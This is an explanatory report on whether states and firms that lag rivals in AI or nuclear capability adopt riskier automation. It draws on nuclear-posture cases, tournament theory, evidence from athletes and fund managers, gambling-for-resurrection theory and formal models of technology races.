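# Why states and firms lagging in AI may adopt riskier automation

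## The claim and its terms

States and companies that trail a rival in an important technology may take risks that the rival can avoid. Scholars have applied this idea to artificial intelligence (AI) and to automation more broadly, suggesting that an actor that is behind might hand more decisions to machines, set its forces to fire sooner, or release systems before they are ready. In a nuclear version of the argument, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) wrote in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that a government which doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack may accept more dangerous kinds of automation than a secure one would.

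The United States and Russia differ on whether a vehicle that carries nuclear weapons needs people aboard. The B-21 Raider, the new American stealth bomber, will fly with two pilots, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement*. MiGFlug's *No Robot at the Controls* (2026) dates the decision to July 2026. Earlier reports had described the aircraft as "optionally manned". The Air Force attributes the choice to the bomber's mission and its own wish to keep experienced aviators, but in 2016 General Robin Rand, then head of the command that runs the bombers, said he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

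Russia is working on Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that would carry a nuclear warhead over long distances. President Vladimir Putin presented it in 2018 as an answer to American missile defences, which Russian leaders fear could help neutralise their deterrent. The *Khabarovsk*, a submarine with launch tubes for Poseidon, began sea trials in August 2026, according to Russian military blogs cited in The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon "nuclear super torpedo" goes to sea* (2026). The Insider adds that nothing confirms Poseidon exists as a finished weapon.

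The two cases do not match exactly, because Poseidon travels one way, like a missile, and missiles have never had crews. Horowitz and colleagues also found no evidence that it can choose its own targets. A closer counterpart to the B-21 is the uncrewed nuclear bomber that a Russian air force general said in 2012 his country could field in the 2040s. Still, the contrast fits the claim, since the side that doubts its forces is experimenting with uncrewed weapons while the side that trusts its forces keeps the crew.

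### Who counts as behind

In this report, a laggard is a state or firm that is behind a rival in a capability both care about, and knows or believes it is. The capability gap is the distance between the two in that particular capability, measured in performance or time. For example, Russia has about 1,718 deployed nuclear warheads and the United States about 1,770, by the estimates in the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026). The two are nearly tied in that capability, but Russia is a laggard in conventional forces. The U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency judged in 2025 that Moscow avoids a direct fight with NATO because it thinks it cannot win a conventional one.

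Lag can be measured, perceived or expected. Measured lag is a gap that an outsider could check: warheads, benchmark scores, months between comparable products.

Perceived lag is an actor's belief that it is behind, which may be mistaken. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that an actor who overestimates a rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. One of their examples is the race for the first atomic bomb, in which the United States feared that Germany was much closer to a weapon than it was. An actor that wrongly thinks it is behind is not actually lagging, but its conduct is still evidence because the argument depends on what actors believe about their position.

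Expected lag is a gap that has not opened yet. During the Cold War, the Kremlin had the KGB develop VRYAN, a computer program that compared Soviet and American strength to alert Soviet leaders when only a pre-emptive nuclear strike would stop the United States from reaching decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to feed it reports that suited their leaders' fears, so the leaders' expectation of lag came partly from those fears. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a modern equivalent, in which officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of an advanced AI system if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

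### What riskier automation means

Riskier automation means giving a machine a task, or a larger share of one, at a higher chance of serious failure than the actor would accept if it were not behind. Automation alone does not qualify, because it can also reduce risk. It has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, and Horowitz and colleagues expect that good uses of it in nuclear operations could give leaders more time in a crisis. The definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe, for example, what Russia would build if it were ahead. Researchers can only approximate that comparison by following one actor as its position changes, comparing a leader and a laggard at the same time, or simulating a race in a laboratory.

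Riskier automation takes three forms, which can overlap: looser human control, a hair-trigger posture and corner-cutting deployment.

Human control is a person's power over a machine's action. A person is "in the loop" if the machine cannot act until that person approves, "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself but the person can stop it, and "out of the loop" if the person can do neither. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches the first two to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" weapons. A bill in the U.S. Congress describes a weapon of the third kind, which, "once activated, can identify, select, or engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 directive uses a more flexible standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of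 force".

An air force that replaced a nuclear bomber's crew with a radio link and an autopilot would loosen human control. Control can also vary between tasks within one system. American law now allows AI in nuclear early warning but reserves the final decision to use the weapons for people, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision. Even where people make the final decision, their control can be nominal. In 2003 the operators of American Patriot air-defence batteries had final authority over firing, yet they trusted mistaken signals from their automated radar systems and shot down two friendly aircraft. Psychologists call this automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine that is usually right instead of using one's own judgment.

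A state has second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, for example from submarines that the attacker cannot find. This capability gives leaders time to check whether an alarm is real. If they doubt they have it, they may feel that they must use their weapons or lose them, and may adopt a hair-trigger posture. One such posture is launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Another is pre-delegation, which gives lower commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. By most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system would have passed launch authority down automatically if contact with the high command was lost.

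A hair-trigger posture is any arrangement of forces that lets them be fired within minutes, on little evidence or with few approvals. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy may be an example. The situations in which the president could authorise nuclear use include "the receipt of reliable data" about a ballistic missile attack, and this wording leaves room for a launch before impact.

Launch on warning can count as a form of automation even when people give every order, because they have only minutes to decide and must rely heavily on what sensors and software report. In 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to judge for himself that the warning was false. According to *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, fear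 of being left behind may push a state towards both more automation in its nuclear forces and launch on warning.

Corner-cutting deployment means putting a system into use with less testing or weaker safeguards than the developer's standards or ordinary practice calls for. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the typical case, in which a company hears of a competitor's breakthrough and cuts short its planned safety evaluations to release its own system sooner.

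### The argument in four premises

Why should being behind lead to any of this? The argument needs four premises about the laggard's situation as the laggard sees it.

1. If it carries on as it is, it expects to lose.
2. Riskier automation gives it a better chance.
3. The added danger costs it less than it would cost the leader, because it would lose anyway or because others share the harm.
4. It has no safer option that does as well.

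In nuclear affairs, a state that expects to lose usually doubts its second strike, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confidence nuclear states have in this ability, the less likely they are to bring AI into their forces in dangerous ways. States that see themselves as highly vulnerable, "such as North Korea or even Pakistan", might find automation more tempting, though Horowitz leaves this as an empirical question for the years ahead. This argument is narrower than a claim about lagging in AI, because it doesn't apply to a government that is far behind in AI but fully confident that its submarines could retaliate.

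Laggards also vary in enmity, race theorists' term for how bad a rival's victory would be for an actor compared with a disaster that harms both. When enmity is low, a laggard can accept coming second.

Whether riskier automation improves the laggard's chances depends on the system. One plausible gain is endurance, since pilots of the older B-2 bomber have flown missions of at most about 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have stayed up for 80, and a bomber in the air is harder to destroy than one on a runway. Russia's Poseidon torpedo is a less convincing case. Horowitz and colleagues judged that it would add only marginally to Russia's deterrent because it cannot reach inland targets. Horowitz also argues that people tend to overestimate how well a new technology works, so a lagging state could accept the added risk for an advantage it won't get.

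The theory of risk-taking from behind rests mainly on the premise that a laggard has less to lose. An actor with a 90% chance of winning puts nearly all of that chance at risk by using a system that may fail badly, while an actor with a 10% chance has little to lose. When the harm falls on outsiders, risk becomes more attractive to any actor, leader or laggard, so this can explain a difference between them only if the leader would bear more of the harm. Better safety can also encourage risk-taking by making each risky act less dangerous, an effect that *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) calls risk compensation. In the paper's model of two states racing for a dangerous technology, this effect can weaken or even reverse the benefit of making the technology safer.

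States and firms that lag in AI also have safer options than riskier automation. A state might hide its missiles better or rely on an ally. A firm might build on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Either might also give up. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that actors who learn they are far behind may concede, which lowers the risk for everyone.

Some alternatives are dangerous but involve no new automation. Russia has rejected American efforts to limit its tactical nuclear weapons, which are usually short-range and meant for use against forces on or near the battlefield. The Congressional Research Service reports that Russia describes these weapons as a way to offset the conventional superiority of the United States and NATO. A laggard can therefore accept more risk while keeping tight control of its machines.

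### Other explanations for the same behaviour

Russia's uncrewed torpedo fits this argument, but it fits several others about as well. Russia is also in an arms race, has about as many warheads as its rival, is an autocracy and has a record of failed weapons tests. Any of these might lead a state that happens to be behind to adopt risky automation. In any supporting case, the lag also has to come before the risk-taking, because caution can itself cause an actor to fall behind.

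Competition alone may lead leaders as well as laggards to cut corners on safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites models in which the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes companies that match one another's cuts until all of them test less than they would like and their ranking is roughly unchanged. A leading country may also relax its rules. In June 2026 President Donald Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Earlier that year the Pentagon had taken coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

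Comparing the leader and the laggard within one race separates the effect of being behind from the effect of competition, which both face. If being behind has its own effect, the laggard should cut more corners on safety than the leader, and fewer once it gets ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development under identical rules. They tracked who was ahead and what the opponent had just done, so their data can help distinguish fear of falling behind from imitation.

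A narrow gap between rivals, rather than being behind, may lead actors to take more risk. When the laggard draws level, risk should peak if closeness is the cause and fall if being behind is. The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* can produce either pattern. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. When they are bitter enemies and the laggard is not far behind, it adopts the technology while behind, and the shared risk drops if it catches up. The behavior of distant laggards doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, because they may give up under both.

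An autocrat who fears a coup, or fears that an officer might refuse to launch, has a reason to automate even when the country is not militarily weak. Horowitz sets out this possibility alongside the argument that insecure states automate, but also notes that rulers who want to centralise force may dislike delegating it to anyone or anything. North Korea is both autocratic and weak, so either explanation could fit it. More useful cases would be a democracy that is losing, an autocracy that leads, or one regime whose military position changes while its politics do not. The tasks a state automates would also be evidence. A ruler worried about disobedience would probably automate the steps where a soldier could refuse an order, whereas one worried about a surprise attack would probably automate early warning, where time is shortest.

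A state or firm that is behind in AI often has less data, less money for testing and fewer good engineers, so its systems may fail more often even if it is as careful as its rival. According to the American intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, Russia is modernising its nuclear arsenal "in the face of multiple failed tests of new systems". Horowitz and colleagues write that Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, partly because they think their early-warning systems are inadequate. In this case, it is hard to separate the effects of poor equipment from those of a deliberate choice to favour speed.

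Evidence that a developer chose to take more risk would help distinguish between the two explanations. Examples include a planned test that the developer skipped, an engineer's warning that a manager overruled, or a safety standard that slipped after a rival's success while the engineers and their tools stayed the same. Accident counts would not help, because both explanations imply more accidents.

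## When being behind makes a gamble worthwhile

The first three premises of the argument describe a choice that anyone losing a contest can face, from a weightlifter to a government at war. Economists and political scientists have studied this choice for decades in settings unrelated to AI. Their work, together with some simple probability, helps show how much danger a laggard might reasonably accept and how far behind it has to be before a gamble is worthwhile.

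### A worked example

Suppose two rivals compete for a single prize. The leader stays where it is, and the laggard starts a distance d behind. The laggard's progress is random and follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. The laggard wins if it gains more than d, which happens with probability Φ(−d/s), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

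In the short run the laggard cannot change the gap d, but it may be able to choose between a predictable method with a small spread and an unpredictable one with a large spread. If it trails by d = 1, a spread of 0.5 gives it a 2.3% chance of winning. A spread of 1 gives it 15.9%, even though its average result is no better. The wider spread makes both very good and very bad results more likely, but finishing far behind loses the same prize as finishing just behind. A leader that made the same change would cut its chance from 97.7% to 84.1%.

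Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, prove a general version of this result, which is central to tournament theory, the economic study of contests in which rank determines the reward. When two rivals enter the final stage, the leader does best by taking no risk and the laggard by taking as much as it can. With three or more competitors, one of those behind may well get lucky, so the leader should play safe only if its lead is large, and otherwise should gamble like everyone else.

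Riskier automation can also fail in a way that is worse than losing. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a disaster −1. The safe method wins with probability P1. The risky method ends in disaster with probability q and otherwise wins with probability P2, so it is worth (1 − q)P2 − q on average. The laggard gains by choosing the risky method if q is below (P2 − P1)/(1 + P2). The table gives this limit for several gaps, with a spread of 0.5 for the safe method and 1 for the risky one. The last column repeats the calculation for a laggard that considers disaster no worse than losing.

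| Gap (d) | Chance of winning, safe method | Chance of winning, risky method | Highest disaster risk worth taking, if disaster = −1 | Highest disaster risk worth taking, if disaster = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 11.5% | 48.6% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 11.7% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 99.9% |
| 4 | almost 0% | 0.003% | 0.003% | almost 100% |

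When disaster is worse than losing, the temptation to gamble is greatest at a moderate gap, peaking at about 13% near d = 0.75. A laggard that has almost caught up gains little from the wider spread of outcomes because the safe method works nearly as well. One that is very far behind also gains little because it will probably lose whatever it does.

The last column has no such peak. It represents extreme enmity, where losing is as bad as the disaster, so a laggard should accept more danger the further behind it is, almost without limit. At the other extreme, if the disaster is ten times as bad as a win is good, a laggard at d = 1 should accept a risk of only 1.3%. Whether distant laggards give up or take extreme risks depends on how bad they think defeat is compared with disaster, which outsiders can rarely measure.

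New technology may also improve average performance, so leaders might cut corners to adopt it too. Suppose that automation moves its user forward by half a unit and leaves the spread at 0.5. A laggard at d = 1 again raises its chance from 2.3% to 15.9% and should accept a disaster risk of up to 11.7%. The leader would raise its chance from 97.7% to 99.9% and should accept a risk of up to about 1.1%, roughly a tenth of the laggard's limit.

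### Trailing athletes

Weightlifting offers an unusually clean test of how rank affects risk-taking because athletes must announce the weight they will attempt. They get three attempts at each of two lifts, and only their best successful attempt at each lift counts. A heavier weight earns a higher score if lifted but is more likely to result in a failed attempt. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. An athlete's highest and lowest positions within an event were 6.4 places apart on average, so the economists could compare the same person on the same day at different ranks. Differences in talent or national training therefore could not explain the results.

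Athletes took more risk when they were behind, unless they were far behind. The weight they announced rose from first place to sixth, then fell, and below seventeenth place it was no different from the leader's. In the simpler estimates, an athlete in sixth place announced 0.65 to 0.9 kilograms more than when in first. After Genakos and Pagliero corrected for the influence of earlier attempts on rank, the difference was at least 1.8 kilograms, half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. The announced weight rose most between first and second place and between third and fourth, where an athlete just misses a gold medal or any medal.

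This pattern resembles the peak in the middle of the worked example, though the study measured rank and the example concerns distance. It supports the first two premises better than the third, because a failed lift does not cancel an earlier successful one. A weightlifter who gambles and fails usually ends up about where a cautious one would have, but a state whose automated weapons fail may end up much worse off than if it had simply lost.

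Genakos and Pagliero cite some similar evidence from football, where Grund and Gürtler found that losing teams were more likely to make a risky substitution.

### Trailing fund managers

Mutual funds compete in something like an annual tournament. Investors move money towards the funds with the best calendar-year returns, and managers earn fees on the money they hold. A fund that is behind in June might therefore take bigger risks to finish near the top in December. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested this on 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991. In the second half of the year, the volatility of returns rose more for mid-year losers than for mid-year winners.

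Later researchers questioned the method. Ranking funds by their first-half results also tends to sort them by how much risk they were taking, and unusual levels of risk drift back towards normal anyway. Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, showed that this drift can be mistaken for a response to rank. After correcting for it, he still found that poorly performing funds raised their risk.

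Another problem is that comparing losers only with winners doesn't show which group changed its risk-taking. Chen and colleagues added the middle group of funds as a baseline, using daily returns from 58,419 fund-years between 1999 and 2022. Relative to that group, the top fifth of funds at mid-year cut their annual volatility by 0.42 percentage points, and the bottom fifth cut theirs by 0.34 points. Within the bottom fifth, funds that were further behind cut more. The gap between leaders and laggards in this sample therefore came from the leaders' greater caution, not from laggards taking more risk.

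Chen and colleagues did not expect the trailing funds to cut risk, and suggest that managers with poor results may fear losing their jobs. When they measured risk in only the last months of the year, the cut was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The cuts were also small relative to the average fund's volatility of 20%.

Hedge funds, which face fewer restrictions, behaved differently. Andrews and Gadgil (2024), in *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting*, used confidential regulatory filings covering 10,274 fund-years from 2013 to 2022. The worst and best performers at mid-year both raised their volatility relative to their peers, and the worst raised it more. Funds also took more risk when they were below their "high-water mark", the previous peak in value that a manager must regain before earning performance fees again. Their monthly volatility rose by about 0.2 percentage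 points, compared with an average of 4%.

Trailing funds raised their risk most when investors could withdraw money easily or when a few investors owned much of the fund, because the manager could then lose a lot of business after a bad year. Funds that borrowed heavily shifted their risk less, perhaps because lenders limited them. So being behind can lead managers to take more risk or less, depending on what they would lose by staying behind, what they would lose if the gamble failed, and who else can object.

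### Gambling for resurrection

A political leader's interests can differ from the country's, just as a fund manager's can differ from the investors'. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, modelled citizens who know much less than their government and so cannot tell whether a war was a sensible decision. The citizens judge by results and remove leaders who lose. This discourages reckless wars, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to continue a war that well-informed citizens would end, since stopping would mean removal from office. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection.

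A gamble can be worthwhile for a leader because the punishment for losing is limited. Chiozza and Goemans explain in *Peace through Insecurity* that a leader who expects to fall soon has little time in office left to lose, so even a small chance of a victory that would extend it can make war worthwhile. The rest of the country may have far more to lose, so the third premise can hold for the leader when it does not hold for the state.

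A gamble can be worthwhile for a losing leader even when voters are well informed. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, assume that everyone knows how the war is going. A group of n people decides whether the leader stays. Each supports the leader with a probability p that depends on the war's outcome, and the leader survives if more than half support them. The chance of survival is then roughly Φ(√n(p − ½)), which rises slowly at first, steeply around p = ½ and then slowly again.

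In a group of 200, a leader heading for support of p = 0.4 has about an 8% chance of staying in office. A strategy that is equally likely to produce p = 0.3 or p = 0.5 leaves average support unchanged but raises this chance to 25%. For a leader heading for p = 0.6, an equally wide gamble would lower the chance from 92% to 75%. Both leaders care only about staying in office, and neither values risk for its own sake.

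Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany's decision in January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking merchant ships of any nation without warning. By late 1916 German generals and politicians believed they would lose a long war. They also feared that a peace without gains would bring down the monarchy, because they had promised the population rewards for its sacrifices and would not offer political reform instead. The submarine campaign might force Britain to negotiate within months but would probably bring the United States into the war. Field Marshal Hindenburg, the army's commander, accepted this: "We count upon war with America and have taken all precautions."

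Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg had long opposed the plan as an all-or-nothing bet. When he asked the admirals what would happen if they were wrong, they asked what he expected by autumn if Germany did not use its submarines. The British government, by contrast, expected to win and could also keep the public's support by extending the vote. Germany's submarines began the campaign in February, and in April President Wilson asked Congress to declare war.

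Germany had begun unrestricted submarine campaigns in 1915 and 1916 and stopped both times after neutral countries protested. The case follows one state that accepted more risk as its prospects worsened, while its form of government stayed the same. But it is only one case, and Goemans and Fey chose it because it suited their model. Germany also had many more submarines in 1917 than in 1915, so the gamble was more likely to succeed.

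Chiozza and Goemans found evidence against the theory in a broader test covering 1,505 national leaders from 1919 to 1992. They estimated each leader's risk of losing office in a given year. Secure leaders started international crises about three times as often as leaders who were likely to lose office. Victory did help leaders stay in power, as the theory requires, but insecure leaders rarely sought it.

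These results are about who starts a crisis, while Downs and Rocke's argument is about who continues a war that is going badly. An insecure leader at peace may still hope to survive by avoiding trouble, an option the German leaders of 1917 no longer had. The finding is still a reason not to assume that a weak government will take risks, especially in peacetime, when states make most decisions about what weapons to build.

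### Prospect theory

The idea of gambling for resurrection assumes that decision-makers calculate coldly. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, explains similar behaviour by how people perceive losses. In one of their experiments, 80% of participants preferred a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the same amounts were losses, 92% preferred the gamble, although its average loss was 3,200 and the certain loss was only 3,000.

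People judge outcomes against a reference point, which is often what they already have or what they expected to have. When they are below that point, they tend to take risks to avoid accepting a loss. Political scientists have applied this idea to foreign policy. Rose McDermott, for example, used it to explain why President Jimmy Carter approved the dangerous 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran after his standing at home and abroad had suffered.

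The two theories predict that different laggards will gamble. If leaders gamble to stay in office, they should stop when their jobs are safe or when losing office becomes less frightening. Debs and Goemans argue along these lines in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* that leaders concede more readily when losing office has milder consequences. If leaders gamble because they cannot accept a loss, a secure dictator might do so as readily as an insecure one. A country that has recently lost its lead would also take more risk than one that has always been behind, even if both trail by the same amount.

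This is hard to test because nobody can observe a reference point directly. A weightlifter in fifteenth place may lift cautiously because a medal is out of reach, as in the worked example, or because he never expected one and so has no sense of loss. And a historian who already knows that a government gambled can nearly always find some loss it was trying to reverse.

### Giving up, freezing and avoiding ruin

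Some laggards stop trying because they have little hope of winning, which economists call the discouragement effect. Chen and colleagues cite two studies, one of them on golf, in which a "superstar" reduces the other players' incentive to try. But less effort does not always mean less risk. They also cite models in which contestants choose both effort and risk, and taking more risk carries no penalty in itself. In these models, the contestant who is behind tries as hard as the leader and also gambles.

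Whether a state or company far behind in AI takes a gamble may depend on how much it costs. Developing an uncrewed nuclear weapon takes years and a lot of money, so a state with little hope of benefiting might not bother. Skipping a test before releasing a product saves money, so a company could do it even after it had stopped investing seriously in the race.

Organisations under pressure may also become more rigid. In 1981 the management scholars Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that a threat leads people and organisations to consider less information, concentrate authority at the top and fall back on familiar routines, a response they called threat rigidity. A military that reacted this way would probably keep its established procedures and refuse to let an unfamiliar machine make decisions. But concentrating authority could instead encourage automation if commanders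 saw it as a way to rely less on subordinates.

James March and Zur Shapira argued that managers focus either on a target they want to reach or on a point below which they would not survive. Managers who are below target but in no danger of ruin tend to take more risk, while those close to ruin may become very careful because they would not survive another loss.

Fund managers provide some evidence for this. *Fund Family Tournament and Performance Consequences*, a study of British unit trusts, found that in falling markets the managers who were ahead at mid-year raised their risk more than those who were behind. Its explanation is that the losing managers were more worried about their jobs.

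This seems to contradict gambling for resurrection, in which people close to ruin take the greatest risks. The two cases differ in whether caution still offers a way to survive. A fund manager with a poor record may keep the job by avoiding another bad quarter. The German leaders of 1917 thought caution meant slow but certain defeat. The first premise, that the laggard expects to lose if it carries on as it is, therefore needs a strict reading. A laggard that expects only to come second, and to survive, often has good reason to be careful.

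### Which laggards face which choice

Like the weightlifter in sixth place, a company slightly behind the leader in a market where the winner takes most of the revenue is close enough for a gamble to work and has a lot to gain. Limited liability strengthens the temptation, because the owners can lose no more than they invested, however much the product harms others. A profitable company with many other products is less likely to gamble, because a disaster with one product could damage the rest.

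North Korea may be tempted by risky methods even though it is very far behind the United States in conventional strength, which by itself should leave it little to gain from them. Its rulers may regard defeat as the end of their regime, and perhaps of their lives, which would put them closer to the last column of the table, where distance increases the temptation. Most states that are far behind in AI face nothing comparable. Another country's success might make them poorer or more dependent, but they would survive it, so they have no reason to risk a catastrophe to prevent it.

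Russia is harder to classify because specialists disagree about what Vladimir Putin would lose if the war in Ukraine ended unsatisfactorily for him. The Nation (2026) suggested in July that he may believe such an ending could threaten his rule, given his long-standing fear of popular uprisings. If so, he has a motive to gamble for resurrection.

*Putin Is Not Trapped* (Omelicheva, 2026) argues that Putin's survival does not depend on victory. Russia's elites rely on the regime for their wealth and safety, the security services watch one another, and censorship and repression make a revolt hard to organise. Omelicheva argues that authoritarian governments usually fall when military failure coincides with a financial crisis and a split among the elite. Foreign Affairs' *Why Putin May Endure* (2022) also notes that autocrats have often outlasted military disasters. Egypt's Gamal Abdel Nasser,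 for example, lost the 1967 war with Israel badly but was still in office when he died.

Omelicheva's account is more specific about how a regime falls, but whether Putin would gamble depends on his beliefs, which are much harder to establish. If he does feel secure, fear of losing office cannot explain Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Russia's doubts about its ability to retaliate could still explain it, as could a wish to regain the Soviet Union's standing.

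## Models and an experiment on technology races

In the calculations so far, the rivals never respond to each other, and each mostly bears the losses from its own gamble. In a race for a dangerous technology, the leader may respond to what the laggard does, and a failure by either can harm both. Economists and political scientists who have modelled such races disagree about whether the danger comes mainly from a laggard trying to catch up, from a close contest or from a leader that won't slow down. Their answers depend largely on whether a laggard can still win and whether its technology can cause a disaster.

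### A race with three levels of knowledge

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states competing to be the first to successfully use a technology, such as an autonomous weapon. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's level. In every period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level, so a laggard may catch up by waiting. Waiting has no penalty of its own, but the rival might win in the meantime.

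Both states decide at the same time whether to wait or deploy. A state that deploys can choose any version of the technology up to its own level of knowledge. A more powerful version raises its chance of winning but also the risk of a disaster. A state at level 2 can therefore make a "full" deployment of its best version, with a high disaster risk δ0, or a "partial" deployment of the weaker level-1 version, with a lower risk δ1. A state at level 1 has only one version, which is at the limit of what it understands, so it runs the full risk whenever it deploys. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without danger.

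A state gets 0 for winning and −e for losing, where e is enmity, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster. Enmity is always below 1, so losing is never as bad as a disaster. An attempt can also fail harmlessly. The race then continues, and the other state may still make its own attempt.

The main result depends on enmity multiplied by what the paper calls low-tech performance, the probability p that deploying the level-1 version ends the race. The name is slightly misleading because a disaster also ends the race, so p can be high even if deployment isn't likely to win it.

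Suppose the two states are tied at level 2. If both wait, they have equal chances of reaching level 3 first, so waiting is worth −e/2 to each. A partial deployment has a probability p of ending the race, which reduces the expected loss by p × e/2, but it adds a disaster risk of δ1. It is therefore worthwhile if p × e/2 > δ1, or equivalently ep > 2δ1. Below that threshold, neither state deploys until it has mastered the technology, so the race carries no risk.

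A laggard at level 1 is in a worse position. When learning is slow and the leader is already deploying, the laggard will almost certainly lose if it waits, so waiting is worth about −e. Deploying reduces this expected loss by about ep but adds the full disaster risk, δ0. The laggard should therefore deploy if ep exceeds roughly δ0. Proposition 2 in the paper generalizes this result, with an upper threshold τ. A tie is riskier than a gap when ep is between the two thresholds, and a gap is riskier when ep is above τ.

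The table works through one example for each zone. It uses the paper's example risks for this result, 11% for a full deployment and 1% for a partial one, along with a 1% chance of learning in each period. Low-tech performance is 14%, which puts the thresholds at 0.02 and about 0.11.

| Enmity (e) | Enmity × low-tech performance | What the laggard does | Chance the race ends in disaster, one state ahead | Chance the race ends in disaster, tied at level 2 |
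|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.014 | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.070 | Waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.126 | Deploys | 41% | 6.8% |

In the middle row, it hardly matters whether the states are tied. The leader is already making partial deployments, and a second state doing the same mostly changes who wins. In the bottom row it matters much more, because the laggard makes attempts that are eleven times as dangerous as the leader's. If it caught up, it would choose to use the same weak version at a risk of 1%.

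Each attempt by the laggard in the bottom row has an 11% chance of causing a disaster and only a 3% chance of winning. The laggard accepts these odds because it expects to lose anyway, and at this level of enmity a disaster is only slightly worse than losing.

A distant laggard waits because its weak version is unlikely to end the race. Since e is below 1, ep cannot exceed p, so a laggard with a nearly useless version waits however much it hates the leader. A capable laggard also waits if it finds losing tolerable. Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to match a new American weapon, whereas Russia might.

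In the basic model, only one size of gap matters, the one between levels 1 and 2, so a laggard is "distant" because its technology is weak, not because it has further to go. An extension in which even level 3 is risky allows larger gaps. A large gap is then the most dangerous position if enmity and low-tech performance are both high, and the safest if either is low. The pattern also holds with more than two states and when a disaster harms only the state that caused it.

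The proof of Proposition 2 requires a low partial risk, a moderate full risk and learning that is either slow or fast, though numerical calculations suggest the result holds more widely. The model also assumes that losing is never as bad as a disaster, so it leaves out a regime that believes defeat would destroy it.

In the model, a leader may deploy a riskier version of its AI if a reckless laggard is about to deploy, hoping to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Leaders and laggards might therefore look equally careless when compared, even though the laggard's position started the problem.

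### When safer technology leads to more disasters

*Safety Not Guaranteed* illustrates risk compensation with a race between two states that have low enmity (e = 0.3) and learn quickly. Partial deployment has a 5% risk of disaster. If full deployment has a 22% risk, neither state deploys while one is ahead, and both deploy partially if they tie. A race that starts with one state ahead then ends in disaster a little under 4% of the time.

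Suppose engineers reduce the risk of a full deployment to 16%. Both states now deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage, and the chance of disaster rises to about 17%. Further improvements make the race safer, because neither state has a more dangerous version left to adopt. But even if engineers cut that risk to 6%, the race would still end in disaster about 6% of the time, more often than when the technology was much more dangerous.

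Contrary to the general claim, the laggard is more cautious than the leader when the full risk is between about 17% and 20%. The leader makes partial deployments in this range, while the laggard waits. The laggard could deploy only at the full risk, and at low enmity it would rather lose the race than take that risk.

Risk compensation matters less between bitter enemies, because they may already be using their most dangerous versions. In that case, a safety improvement simply makes those versions safer.

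### Why a close race may be more dangerous

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an earlier and simpler model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1 and gives up some performance to achieve it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, with the winner's safety level as the probability of avoiding disaster and a payoff of zero for everyone if disaster occurs.

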